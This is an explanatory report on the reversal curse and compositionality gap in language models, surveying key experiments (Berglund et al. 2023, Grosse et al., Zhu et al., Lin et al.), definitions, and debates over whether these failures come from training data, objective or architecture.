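# The reversal curse and the compositionality gap: intrinsic limits of language models or effects of training data?

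## What are the reversal curse and the compositionality gap?

The reversal curse and the compositionality gap are two ways in which large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fail to use facts they have learned. A model with the reversal curse can complete a fact in the order its training texts gave it, but not in the reverse order. A model with a compositionality gap can state two facts separately but wrongly answers a question that requires both. Researchers described these failures in 2022 and 2023 and have since disagreed about whether they come from how the models are trained or how they are built.

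### How a language model holds a fact

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Most language models in use work from left to right like this and are called autoregressive.

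The probabilities come out of a neural network, a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters or, more loosely, weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Training sets their values. At each position in a text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, then nudges the weights so that this token becomes a little more probable. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, training pushes up the sum

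log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where the bar means "given". This goal is the training objective, and its usual name is next-token prediction.

Developers do most of this work in pretraining, a pass over an enormous collection of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1). Finetuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A company may finetune a model to follow instructions, while researchers studying the two failures often use finetuning to teach a model a few dozen or a few thousand new facts.

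Training adjusts a model's weights rather than building a table of facts. If a model has learned the name of Tom Cruise's mother, its weights make the right name probable after the words "Tom Cruise's mother is". Here, saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that it answers the direct question correctly.

A model can also get a fact from the prompt, the text that a user types in. Researchers then say that the fact is in context. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the context and the network's temporary activations, the intermediate results of its calculation. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much easier this is. A prompt can state that the mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula and that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, and then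 ask for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Models can find "Lula" because both facts are in the prompt. Without those statements, a model has to get both facts from its weights, and both failures arise in this harder setting.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first failure its name in *The Reversal Curse*. In their best-known example, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer who Tom Cruise's mother is (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. They suspected that word order was the cause, since people who write about this family almost always mention the famous son before his mother.

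"A is B" is shorthand for any statement in which one item comes before another. Under Berglund and colleagues' strict definition, a model has the reversal curse if, after training only on "A is B", it gives the name A no higher probability than a random name when prompted with B. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a looser definition in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. They write a fact as aRb, where R is a relation such as "is the child of", and its reverse as bR⁻¹a, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation, "is the parent of". A model has the curse if it handles aRb well but has trouble with bR⁻¹a. A model that correctly answered 90% of forward questions and 50% of reversed ones would have the curse under the loose definition but not under the strict one.

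Reversing a fact requires inverting the relation, not just swapping the names. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) note in *The Factorization Curse* that "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. A model that had learned to swap names blindly would therefore pass some reversal tests but also draw false conclusions.

Berglund and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect a model that learns "A is B" to also learn "B is A". People vary their word order, so a text that contains "A is B" often contains "B is A" too. A model that had learned this regularity in pretraining would raise the probability of the reverse whenever it encountered the forward statement. The fact that the reverse follows logically is a weaker reason, because a language model learns to predict what people write, true or false.

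Models can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so a failure to understand what "mother" and "son" mean can't explain the curse either. The curse applies to facts stored in the weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied this contrast in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by giving models the same information once through finetuning and once in context.

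The Tom Cruise example illustrates the reversal curse well, but it is poor evidence because outsiders do not know how often GPT-4's training texts named Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son. Researchers therefore prefer synthetic facts, which they make up and teach to the model themselves, so that they know exactly which order it has seen. Berglund and colleagues used fictitious celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". Lampinen and colleagues even used nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon").

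### The compositionality gap

The other failure occurs on questions that require two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses an example that amounts to "Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?" Answering it takes one lookup from the song to John Lennon and another from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Each lookup is a hop, and each stored relation between two items is an atomic fact. Lennon, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity.

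A model can get to Ono in two ways. It may first write out the intermediate step, "The singer of Imagine is John Lennon", in what is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. This helps because an autoregressive model takes its own earlier output as input, so once it has written "John Lennon", only a one-hop question remains. Or the model may answer at once, which requires the network to combine the facts internally. This is called latent reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) studies this second route, so it excludes cases where a model generates the bridge entity before its answer.

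A wrong answer to a two-hop question has two possible explanations, as Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, set out: the model lacks one of the facts, or it has both and cannot put them together. More facts would fix the one and do nothing for the other. The compositionality gap, which Ofir Press and colleagues documented in 2022, is meant to isolate the failure to combine. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measure it by asking three questions for each example: the first hop alone, the second hop alone and the combination. Then

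compositionality gap = (examples with both hops right and the combination wrong) ÷ (examples with both hops right).

In a hypothetical test, a model is asked 100 two-hop questions, and also asked about each hop separately. It gets both hops right for 60 of the questions. Of these 60, it answers the combined question correctly in 36 cases and wrongly in 24, so the compositionality gap is 24/60, or 40%. The other 40 questions do not count because the model was missing at least one of the two facts it needed to combine.

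Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the gap by subtraction in *AgentCoMa*, a set of test questions that mix common sense and arithmetic. They take the share of questions with both steps right and subtract the share of combined questions right. Suppose the invented model also guessed 4 of the 40 remaining questions correctly. Its combined accuracy is then 40%, and the gap by subtraction is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points, half the 40% that the fraction gives for the same answers. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports how often the combination succeeds when both steps are right, which is 60% for the invented model. Below, "gap" means the fraction of questions with both steps right where the combination fails.

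A single question can involve both failures. If a model has only ever seen "John Lennon sang Imagine", going from the song to the singer requires a reversal, and the model may fail the two-hop question for that reason alone. The fraction excludes the question if the separate test of the first hop also starts from the song, because the model then fails that test.

### Four possible causes and how to test them

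A model might fail in either way because it is too small, had too little training, or was trained on the wrong kind of text. The cause might also be the training objective or the architecture, meaning the design of the network. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one and keeping the others fixed, but this is hard to do.

**Scale.** Jurafsky and Martin name three main influences on a model's performance: the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of computation used in training. A model short of any of these may fail at things that a bigger or longer-trained one does easily. To test for this, an experimenter can use a larger model, make more passes over the texts, or add more texts of the same kind. If the errors then disappear, scale was the problem. The added texts must be of the same kind because a web collection ten times larger may well contain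 a page that starts with Mary Lee Pfeiffer, which changes the kind of data as well as the amount. With synthetic facts, the experimenter can avoid this by adding a thousand paraphrases that all keep the original order.

The failures may come from the training data, if the model could learn the reverse, or the combination, from texts it never got. To test this, researchers keep the model and the objective the same and change the training set, for example by adding reversed sentences or examples that already combine two facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) adds statements that map an entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

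Researchers disagree about what counts as overcoming the reversal curse through training data. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that special data "circumvent the problem" because they reduce how much the model has to generalize. This objection is fair when the added text contains the tested answer, since the model has then just learned a second fact. It is much weaker when the additions concern other people and other facts, and the model goes on to reverse a fact that it saw in only one direction. Both outcomes would count against a fixed limit of the network, but only the second shows that the model has learned to reverse facts.

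The next-token prediction objective trains a model on "A is B" to give B a high probability after A, or p(B | A). Lv and colleagues note that this does not guarantee a high p(A | B). *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) calls the training signal "intrinsically directional". It is more natural to suspect the objective of causing the reversal curse than the compositionality gap, since a model can fail a two-hop question even when every step runs in the trained direction.

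This can be tested by training on the same texts with another objective. In one such objective, a stretch of text is hidden and the model must fill it in using the words on both sides. If the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" is hidden, the model must predict the name (A) from the description (B). A clean comparison requires a network that can be trained with either objective. Lv and colleagues used GLM, a family of models that supports both. Kitouni and colleagues used a network suited to each objective and then, as a check, ran all the objectives on the same network.

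**Architecture.** Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. To answer a two-hop question, a model has to identify John Lennon in a layer early enough for later layers to look up his spouse, and those later layers must be capable of that lookup. Researchers can test whether the design is an obstacle by changing it while keeping the facts and training objective the same. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) run the signal through the same layers twice, so that whatever does the first lookup is also available for the second.

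Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to missing inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to generalize in one way rather than another. Their alternative model predicts internal representations of people and things instead of tokens. They present it as a model design, and it doesn't use special data, but it also replaces the usual training objective. Its success would therefore be evidence about the architecture and training objective together.

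The first studies found both failures in small and large models alike. A model with 100 billion parameters usually has more layers than one with 1 billion from the same family, but both are transformers trained on the same kind of text with the same objective. If the failure is just as bad in the larger model, that counts against small size as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether data, objective or architecture is responsible, because none of them varied. Many readers still took the finding as a sign that the failures were built in.

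Even the evidence that scale does not help is incomplete. A finetuning experiment typically gives every model the same small set of documents, so if larger models do no better, that still doesn't show what ten times the training would do. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that they were trying to prove a negative, and that some setting they did not try might avoid the curse. Yang and colleagues, in the study with the Stevie Wonder prompt, are also cautious about latent reasoning, writing that a lack of it would point to limits of the transformer architecture *or* of training.

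Causes can also act jointly. The reversal curse may require both one-directional text and a one-directional objective, in which case changing either would remove it, and two teams could each report having found the cause. A successful repair shows that one change is enough, but it does not rule out other causes.

In this report, a limit is therefore intrinsic only if no feasible training data would remove it while the architecture and the objective stay the same. A model that fails because it lacked training that would have helped is undertrained, whether it needed more training or a different kind. Kitouni and colleagues call the reversal failure inherent in next-token prediction. Their claim would be refuted if an ordinary next-token transformer learned facts in one direction and, after some change to the rest of its training text, answered in the other.

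## What did the 2023 reversal experiments find?

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues looked for a setting in which a model trained on "A is B" would answer A when given B, and found none. Two of the team, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, had come across the failure by chance during an earlier project on what models can infer from training documents that are not in the prompt. The team then ran three experiments. In two they trained models on invented material, and in the other they asked models about real celebrities.

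### Invented celebrities

For the main experiment, GPT-4 generated names and descriptions of fictional people, with each description meant to fit only one person. The researchers randomly divided the name-description pairs into three groups of 30. In the first group, every training sentence put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…"). In the second, the description came first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers included them as a hint to the models that such facts can be stated in either order, and never tested the models on them. The training set had 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used for that fact, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

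The researchers finetuned GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested each fact with ten prompts, either questions or sentence openings, that were not in the training data, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. The table shows the largest model's scores and those from a later run that trained the smallest model on more facts and more paraphrases.

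| Order in training | Model and facts per group | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | GPT-3 175B, 30 facts | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | GPT-3 175B, 30 facts | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | GPT-3 350M, 100 facts | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Description first | GPT-3 350M, 100 facts | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Name-first facts scored low in the trained direction partly because the marking required word-for-word answers, and a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are harder to explain, because even a model that answered every description with a random name from the right group of 30 would score about 3%. GPT-3 may have learned to answer descriptions with names from the other two groups, since those were the only names it had practised producing after a description.

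Exact matching could miss a model that had partly learned the reverse, so the researchers also gave GPT-3 the description from each name-first fact and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. Even a weak link from description to name should make the right name more probable on average. They ran this comparison three times on each of the four model sizes and found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the right name was slightly less probable than the random one. A comparison over 30 facts could miss a very small effect, but the results show no sign of one in the right direction, so the models met the strict definition of the curse as well as the loose one.

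Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to eliminate the effect. They tested the smallest GPT-3 model with 20 combinations of learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and batch size (how many documents go into each update). They repeated the experiment on Llama-1, a family of models from Meta, and enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents. They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains a short string of artificial inputs placed before the prompt. After prompt tuning on one fact about Daphne Barrington, Llama was no better at predicting her name from her own description than from an irrelevant text.

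The abstract sums this up by calling the curse "not alleviated by data augmentation", which sounds broader than what the experiments tested. The paraphrases always kept the original order, so 30 or even 100 of them for a name-first fact only gave the model more text in the same direction. The only other kind of data added was a group of facts shown in both orders, which was weak training in reversal. The model could learn each order of those facts separately, and nothing in training rewarded it for deriving one from the other. Berglund and colleagues did expect pretraining to have taught the pattern already, and they added these facts in case models treat synthetic facts differently.

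### Instructions in the wrong order

Another experiment included a much bigger hint. It used questions that were each paired with an arbitrary answer, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". The researchers trained some Llama-1 models on instructions that put the question first, along the lines of "Answer this question with that answer", and others on the same content in the form "Answer with that answer when you see this question". Each training set had instructions for 1,100 pairs, and for 1,000 of them it also included a worked example, with the question followed by its answer. The researchers tested the models on the other 100 pairs, which had only instructions.

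Models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all scored above 80% when the instruction had put the question first, and below 7% when it had put the answer first. The few correct responses in the answer-first case were probably luck. The prescribed answers fit their questions, so a model that gives any answer it remembers on roughly the right topic will sometimes be correct. Accuracy in this case fluctuated between 0 and 7% throughout training.

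A thousand examples therefore helped no more than thirty. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a model doesn't learn reversal merely from seeing many facts in both orders. But this experiment has the same weakness as the first, because the model can learn the answer directly from a worked example without using the backward instruction that goes with it.

### Real celebrities and their parents

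The experiment behind the Tom Cruise example involved no finetuning. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. The researchers then asked it to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time.

The abstract reports the two percentages together, but they have different bases. The 79% is a share of all the parents asked about, while the 33% is a share of the pairs that GPT-4 had itself supplied, on which its forward score is 100% by construction. The 33% is also generous, because the researchers asked ten times and accepted a single correct answer, to allow for parents with several children. Elsewhere they report 28%, apparently the average over the ten tries. However, selecting the pairs by forward success biases the comparison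 against the reverse direction.

GPT-4 might also have failed to name the child because OpenAI had finetuned it to avoid giving out information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues checked this with the Llama-1 base models, which had no such finetuning, and found that these models too were much better at naming the parent than the child.

Berglund and colleagues could not check GPT-4's training data, so they call the conclusions tentative. The model may have failed to name some parents' children because its training data rarely mentioned those parents. The researchers later conceded that Tom Cruise was a poor example, after a reader objected that his mother goes by several names. GPT-4 could sometimes identify him if the prompt was worded differently. They suggested testing less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

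Some readers had seen the same pattern in their own use. One had asked ChatGPT what work earned Ed Witten the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, in 1990, and it replied that he had never won one. When asked who won the medal in 1990, it included Witten among the winners.

### Does the failure extend to pretraining?

Models get most of their facts from pretraining, but Berglund and colleagues tested finetuning because it was cheaper. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same asymmetry a month earlier in pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how its output would change if a particular text were added to the training set.

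Grosse and colleagues first noticed the effect in real training texts. They looked for the texts that most influenced a model to complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". These texts varied a lot in wording, but they consistently mentioned the office before the name.

The researchers then wrote test sentences about Zorald Pfaff, the first president of an invented country. Sentences that mentioned the office before Pfaff had a strong influence on the model's ability to name him, regardless of wording. The influence dropped when Pfaff came first. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence did not change the remaining influence, which showed that the sentence had made the model slightly more likely to produce the name "Zorald Pfaff" without teaching it who the president was.

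Translation showed the same pattern. For a model translating English into Mandarin, the most helpful training texts mostly had the English first. One example scored 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the languages swapped, barely above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. This matters for the dispute over what "is" means because a translation is useful in both directions, whatever verb connects the two halves.

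It is not entirely clear how far the Pfaff result applies to pretraining, because the method estimates the effect of a small change to an already trained model. This is closer to one extra step of finetuning than to pretraining from the start. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this and write that models could still learn to generalize across word order through processes the method does not capture.

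Several people predicted in the autumn of 2023 that models would do better if they learned the facts in pretraining. When Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted their introduction on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter called Max H argued that the experiment had exposed a limit of finetuning. On this view, a strong model has already learned before finetuning that Daphne Barrington is nobody in particular, and the new documents have to overcome that. Max H predicted that if the same facts were included in pretraining, their order would matter less for strong models, perhaps not at all. Owain Evans, who led the project, disagreed and pointed to the influence functions and the celebrity experiment. Neither could settle the matter, because the influence functions were approximate and the celebrity experiment used models whose training data was unknown. Training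 a model from scratch on known facts could settle it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published such an experiment days after the paper appeared, and their models also failed in reverse.

### Andrew Mayne's objection

Mayne (2023) raised a more technical challenge in *Is the Reversal Curse Real?*. OpenAI's finetuning service took each training example in two parts, a prompt and a completion. For a name-first fact, the prompt might be "Daphne Barrington is" and the completion the rest of the sentence. If the model is trained only to predict the completion, it is never trained to produce the name, so its later failure to do so would not be surprising.

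Daniel Paleka's LessWrong summary of the objection describes two changes that Mayne made to the original set-up. He put the whole sentence into the completion, so that the model had to predict the name as well, and he attached the made-up description to a famous name, Tom Cruise. With both changes, GPT-3.5 could sometimes go from the description to the name, but it could not with the new format alone and an unknown name such as Uriah Hawthorne.

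One of the paper's authors replied that they *had* trained on the prompts, as an appendix states, which answers the main criticism. The same author offered another explanation of the success: after finetuning on many sentences about Tom Cruise and nobody else, the model may have become more likely to say "Tom Cruise" in response to any prompt. One could test this by asking the finetuned model about an unrelated description and checking whether it gives the same name. Grosse and colleagues had run the equivalent check on Zorald Pfaff and found that an apparent success was a failure.

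Paleka also worried that outsiders can't be sure what OpenAI's finetuning service does with their data or whether the service stays the same from month to month. This is a fair concern about the GPT-3 results, but it doesn't apply to the Llama-1 results, because Berglund and colleagues trained those models themselves on a computing cluster.

### A flaw in neural networks?

The first version of the abstract called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction". The later version drops that phrase and adds that models can make the deduction in context. The body of the paper describes the result as a failure of meta-learning, meaning that pretraining had not taught the models to use the tendency of facts to appear in both orders.

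Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, drew a much broader conclusion from the result. He saw in it a defect he had described in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He argues that such networks have no explicit variables, nothing that stands for "any A" and "any B", and so cannot extend a relation beyond their training examples. He traces the point to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that a mind able to think of *a* in relation to *b* must also be able to think of *b* in relation to *a*. Marcus concluded that the field needed new mechanisms, perhaps "neurosymbolic" ones that combine networks with explicit rules. A writer on the linguistics blog Language Log called the paper one of the clearest recent arguments for that approach.

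The results with facts in the prompt fit this reading poorly. Berglund and colleagues put facts about the same invented people in GPT-3's prompt, along with three demonstrations of the task. All four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one. No model could have seen these names in pretraining, so the networks were applying a pattern to new items, which Marcus says they cannot do. He knew of such successes and attributed them to template matching. He has a point, because a model can pass this test by copying the name out of the prompt. But a network that handles new names in the prompt and fails on stored ones seems to have a problem with storage or retrieval, which is a narrower fault than lacking variables.

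jbetker (2023), in *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, drew this narrower conclusion and treated the curse as a feature of how networks look up knowledge, with no bearing on whether they can reason. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, was not surprised by it either. To him a stored fact is an entry in a look-up table that runs one way, and the reverse would need an entry of its own.

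Another group of critics, commenting on both sites, thought the models might be right not to reverse the statements. "The apple is red" does not imply that red is the apple, and "Socrates is a man" does not reverse either. One commenter defended the failure as proper caution. This argument does not fit the main experiment well. Uriah Hawthorne is *the* composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and as others replied, the definite article removes the ambiguity. Caution also can't explain the probabilities. Even if it is unclear whether a statement reverses, Hawthorne should be a better guess than a random name, but GPT-3 did not assign his name a higher probability.

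A subtler version of the objection relies on the fact that language models predict human text. If 20,000 people write "A is B" and nobody writes "B is A", a good predictor might learn that people avoid the second form. Berglund and colleagues grant something close to this when they say that a model could have inferred the reverse and still not output it, because it predicts what people write. Their data were lopsided in this way, with 30 paraphrases in one order and none in the other. Still, ordinary writing gives a model little reason to expect that people would avoid reversing a statement about a film director.

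The writer gwern asked why the curse matters, arguing that if a model falls short of a logical ideal but loses nothing in practice, that may count against the ideal. One of the paper's co-authors had similarly noted that people had not noticed the curse until then and that many facts appear in both orders. Gwern also asked why the team had not tried training on reversed text, the most obvious remedy. Nanda expected it to work but thought it would sidestep the interesting question. The co-author agreed that it would likely work, and explained that the team wanted a model that gets from B to A without seeing any document in which B comes first. The paper's claim that "nothing helps" therefore covers only remedies within that restriction, which deliberately excluded reversed text.

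### Do people have it too?

Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, predicted that an experiment on people would give the same result as GPT-4, because people file what they know about a celebrity's family under the celebrity. Caspar Oesterheld expected the opposite. He thought many people who couldn't recall the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer might still recognise it, and so would find the question about her son easier. He also suspected that "Who was born in Ulm?" is easier than "Where was Einstein born?", even though texts more often name Einstein first. A fair test would need two equally familiar items, such as neighbouring letters of the alphabet, which people do find harder to recite backwards.

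Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which people recalled sequences less well backwards than forwards, and one suggesting that the two directions use different mechanisms. They also cite research in which other primates often failed to reverse an order they had learned. But reciting a list backwards is a different task from answering who the first woman in space was, and they know of no human effect as stark as a drop to zero. Marcus rejected the comparison with humans altogether, arguing that nobody would excuse a calculator for being slow at sums that people find hard.

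Evans suggested that people may well learn in one direction too, and then produce the other direction themselves. Someone learning Spanish who repeats "casa, house, casa, house", for example, practises both orders. If that is right, people avoid the curse by supplying their own extra training data, which the finetuned models had no opportunity to do. Evans called the idea highly speculative, and neither he nor the commenters tested it.

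## Why does learning "A is B" not teach "B is A"?

Part of the answer lies in the training objective. Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Leaving out the small words, the sentence adds two terms to the sum that training pushes up:

log p(Daphne Barrington) + log p(director of "A Journey Through Time" | Daphne Barrington).

The first term makes the name more likely at the start of any text, and the second makes the film more likely after the name. The reverse question depends on p(Daphne Barrington | director of "A Journey Through Time"), which is not in the sum.

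But models often get better at things that training does not directly reinforce. GPT-3 could answer questions about the invented celebrities in wordings it had never seen, as long as the order stayed the same. Berglund and colleagues suggest a reason why the reverse doesn't improve too. An update on "A is B" may change the model's internal representation of A so that it contains information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would make sense, but they call the update "myopic" because it depends on how well the model predicts B from A now, not on whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

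### A one-way lookup table

Neel Nanda's comparison with a lookup table fills in how this might work inside a transformer. The network has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which respond to a pattern at one position and add something to the signal there. For "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", Nanda imagines roughly these steps:

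1. An early attention head copies "Tom" to the position of "Cruise".
2. A neuron responds to the combination of "Cruise" here and "Tom" just before. It adds the instruction to output "Mary", then "Lee", then "Pfeiffer".
3. "Mary" goes straight to the output, and later attention heads carry the other two names to the positions that need them.

The network recognises the name "Tom Cruise" in its early layers, using a neuron's input weights, but produces the name using output weights and later layers. To answer the reverse question, it would need another neuron that recognises "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and outputs "Tom". Training on the forward sentence strengthens the first neuron but doesn't train the second. When the fact is in the prompt, the network can answer in either direction without such a neuron, because an attention head can find the earlier sentence and copy the name from it.

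Nanda offered this as an intuition and did not test it. If it is right, a remedy must train the model to produce A from B, and this training will add a second entry to the table without making the first one reversible.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested both predictions on models that had learned to reverse facts by filling in hidden words. When the researchers never hid A, so that the models never had to produce it, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test. They also compared the network's internal states when it recalled B from A and when it recalled A from B. If the model had one two-way record of the fact, these states should be similar, but they were far apart. Given the change between two states, a simple classifier could not reliably tell whether it led from a fact to its reverse or to some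 other fact. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, as the researchers point out, so a more complicated link between the two directions remains possible.

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) examined the layers of models trained on family relations. In models without the curse, the middle and later layers had a bilinear structure, in which a relation acts like a table of numbers that links one person's vector to another's and can be read from either side. Models with the curse had almost none of this structure. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a network can store a relation in a form that works in both directions.

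### Weights from A to B and from B to A

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, turned the lookup-table intuition into a theorem. They studied how training changes the weights of very small models. In the simplest case, the weights form a table W with a row for each input token and a column for each possible next token. The entry W[i, j] is the score of token j when the input is token i, and the model converts scores into probabilities:

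p(j | i) = exp(W[i, j]) / Σₖ exp(W[i, k]).

Training on "i, then j" raises W[i, j] and lowers the other entries in row i. It leaves row j alone. Take a vocabulary of four names with every weight at zero, so that each name has a probability of 25% after any other. One update on "Alice, then Bob", with a learning rate of 1, gives these weights:

| Input | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
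| Alice | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of Bob after Alice has risen to about 48%, but the probability of Alice after Bob is still 25%, and more updates on the same pair would not change it.

Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this in which each token is a random vector and the training set shows every pair except the tested one in both orders, for example authors with their books. The model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still fail on the one reverse it has not seen. Their main theorem covers a one-layer transformer and three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for inverse relations such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". The probability of the right answer tends to 1 in the trained direction, but in the other direction it never exceeds 1/M, the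 chance of picking the right token at random from a vocabulary of M tokens.

The same argument applies to questions that need two facts. Training on "A → B" raises W[A, B], and training on "B → C" raises W[B, C], but neither raises W[A, C]. Zhu and colleagues call this intransitivity and prove that the probability of answering C from A also stays at or below 1/M. They explain that a reasoning trace helps because a model that writes down B first can then use row B to get to C.

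The proofs rely on strong simplifications. Each entity is a single token, the weights start at zero, and the analysis treats products of several weight matrices as one table that training adjusts directly. The last token of the prompt also cannot attend to itself. In a three-token sentence, that token is the relation, so the relation cannot affect the model's output. The model therefore gives the same answer for "is the parent of" and "is the child of". If it has learned who Alice's parent is, it will also output the parent when prompted for her grandparent.

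Another problem with using the theorem as evidence of an intrinsic limit is that its model cannot generalize from one pair to the next. If the researchers test the reverse of a pair, its B never comes first in the training data, so B's row never changes, and no other row affects it. The theorem shows where next-token training puts a fact, but not what a network with shared weights might do with it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* drops one of the simplifications, the merging of two matrices into one, and proves that a one-layer model can then learn the reverse with the help of statements like "The name of Alice is Alice".

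Zhu and colleagues also tested their theory on larger networks. They trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on 200 pairs of made-up entities, 140 in both orders and 60 in only one. After 3,000 passes over the data, the model predicted the trained sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 reversed sentences left out of training. The scores inside the model were large for every direction in the training set and close to zero for the missing directions, which matched the theory. The result was the same with 12 or 48 layers, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, and with names two or three tokens long. The curse disappeared when the forward fact was in the prompt.

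The two-step version failed in the same way unless the three entities in a chain shared a token, as in "A 17", "B 17" and "C 17". The model could then go directly from the first entity to the third, but it may not have combined any facts, since copying the number is enough.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model may need to see B after A in the same training sequence before it can predict B from A. They considered a symmetric loss, which would reward both directions at once, but a model trained that way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John". They also considered forcing the weights to respect each pair of inverse relations, but judged this impractical because there are so many relations.

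### When the model can choose from a list

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found that models seemed to reverse facts when answering multiple-choice questions. They finetuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on facts about celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. They then asked about each celebrity with an open question and with a four-option question, where guessing would score 25%. The table gives the range across the six models. The open scores measure how much of the right answer appears in the response.

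| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description (reverse) | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Name (reverse) | 5–11% | 24–28% |

On open questions, the models showed the usual reversal curse. With four options, however, they did well in both directions on name-first facts and no better than chance in either direction on description-first facts. The third row is odd because a model could say who composed "Abyssal Melodies" when asked outright, but could not pick Uriah Hawthorne from a list of four names. Two models with 70 billion parameters behaved the same way.

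Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "thinking bias" that makes models start from names when they recall facts about people. To test this, they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. For description-first facts, what the models wrote began with a name in 71–99% of cases. One model, asked about "Abyssal Melodies", wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him. Measurements of each word's influence on the answer also suggested that the names mattered most, especially in the middle and later layers.

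Lin and colleagues take the success on name-first facts as a sign that models understand that A and B are the same person, and that the curse is a problem of recall. The first claim goes a bit too far, because when the options are names, a model can look up each name in the trained direction and check which description fits the question. This requires no reverse entry, so the result is compatible with Nanda's one-way table. The result does show that a model can use a stored fact to answer a reverse question if the prompt supplies the name the fact starts from. How often the names and descriptions appeared together does not explain the success, because the description-first facts paired them just as often.

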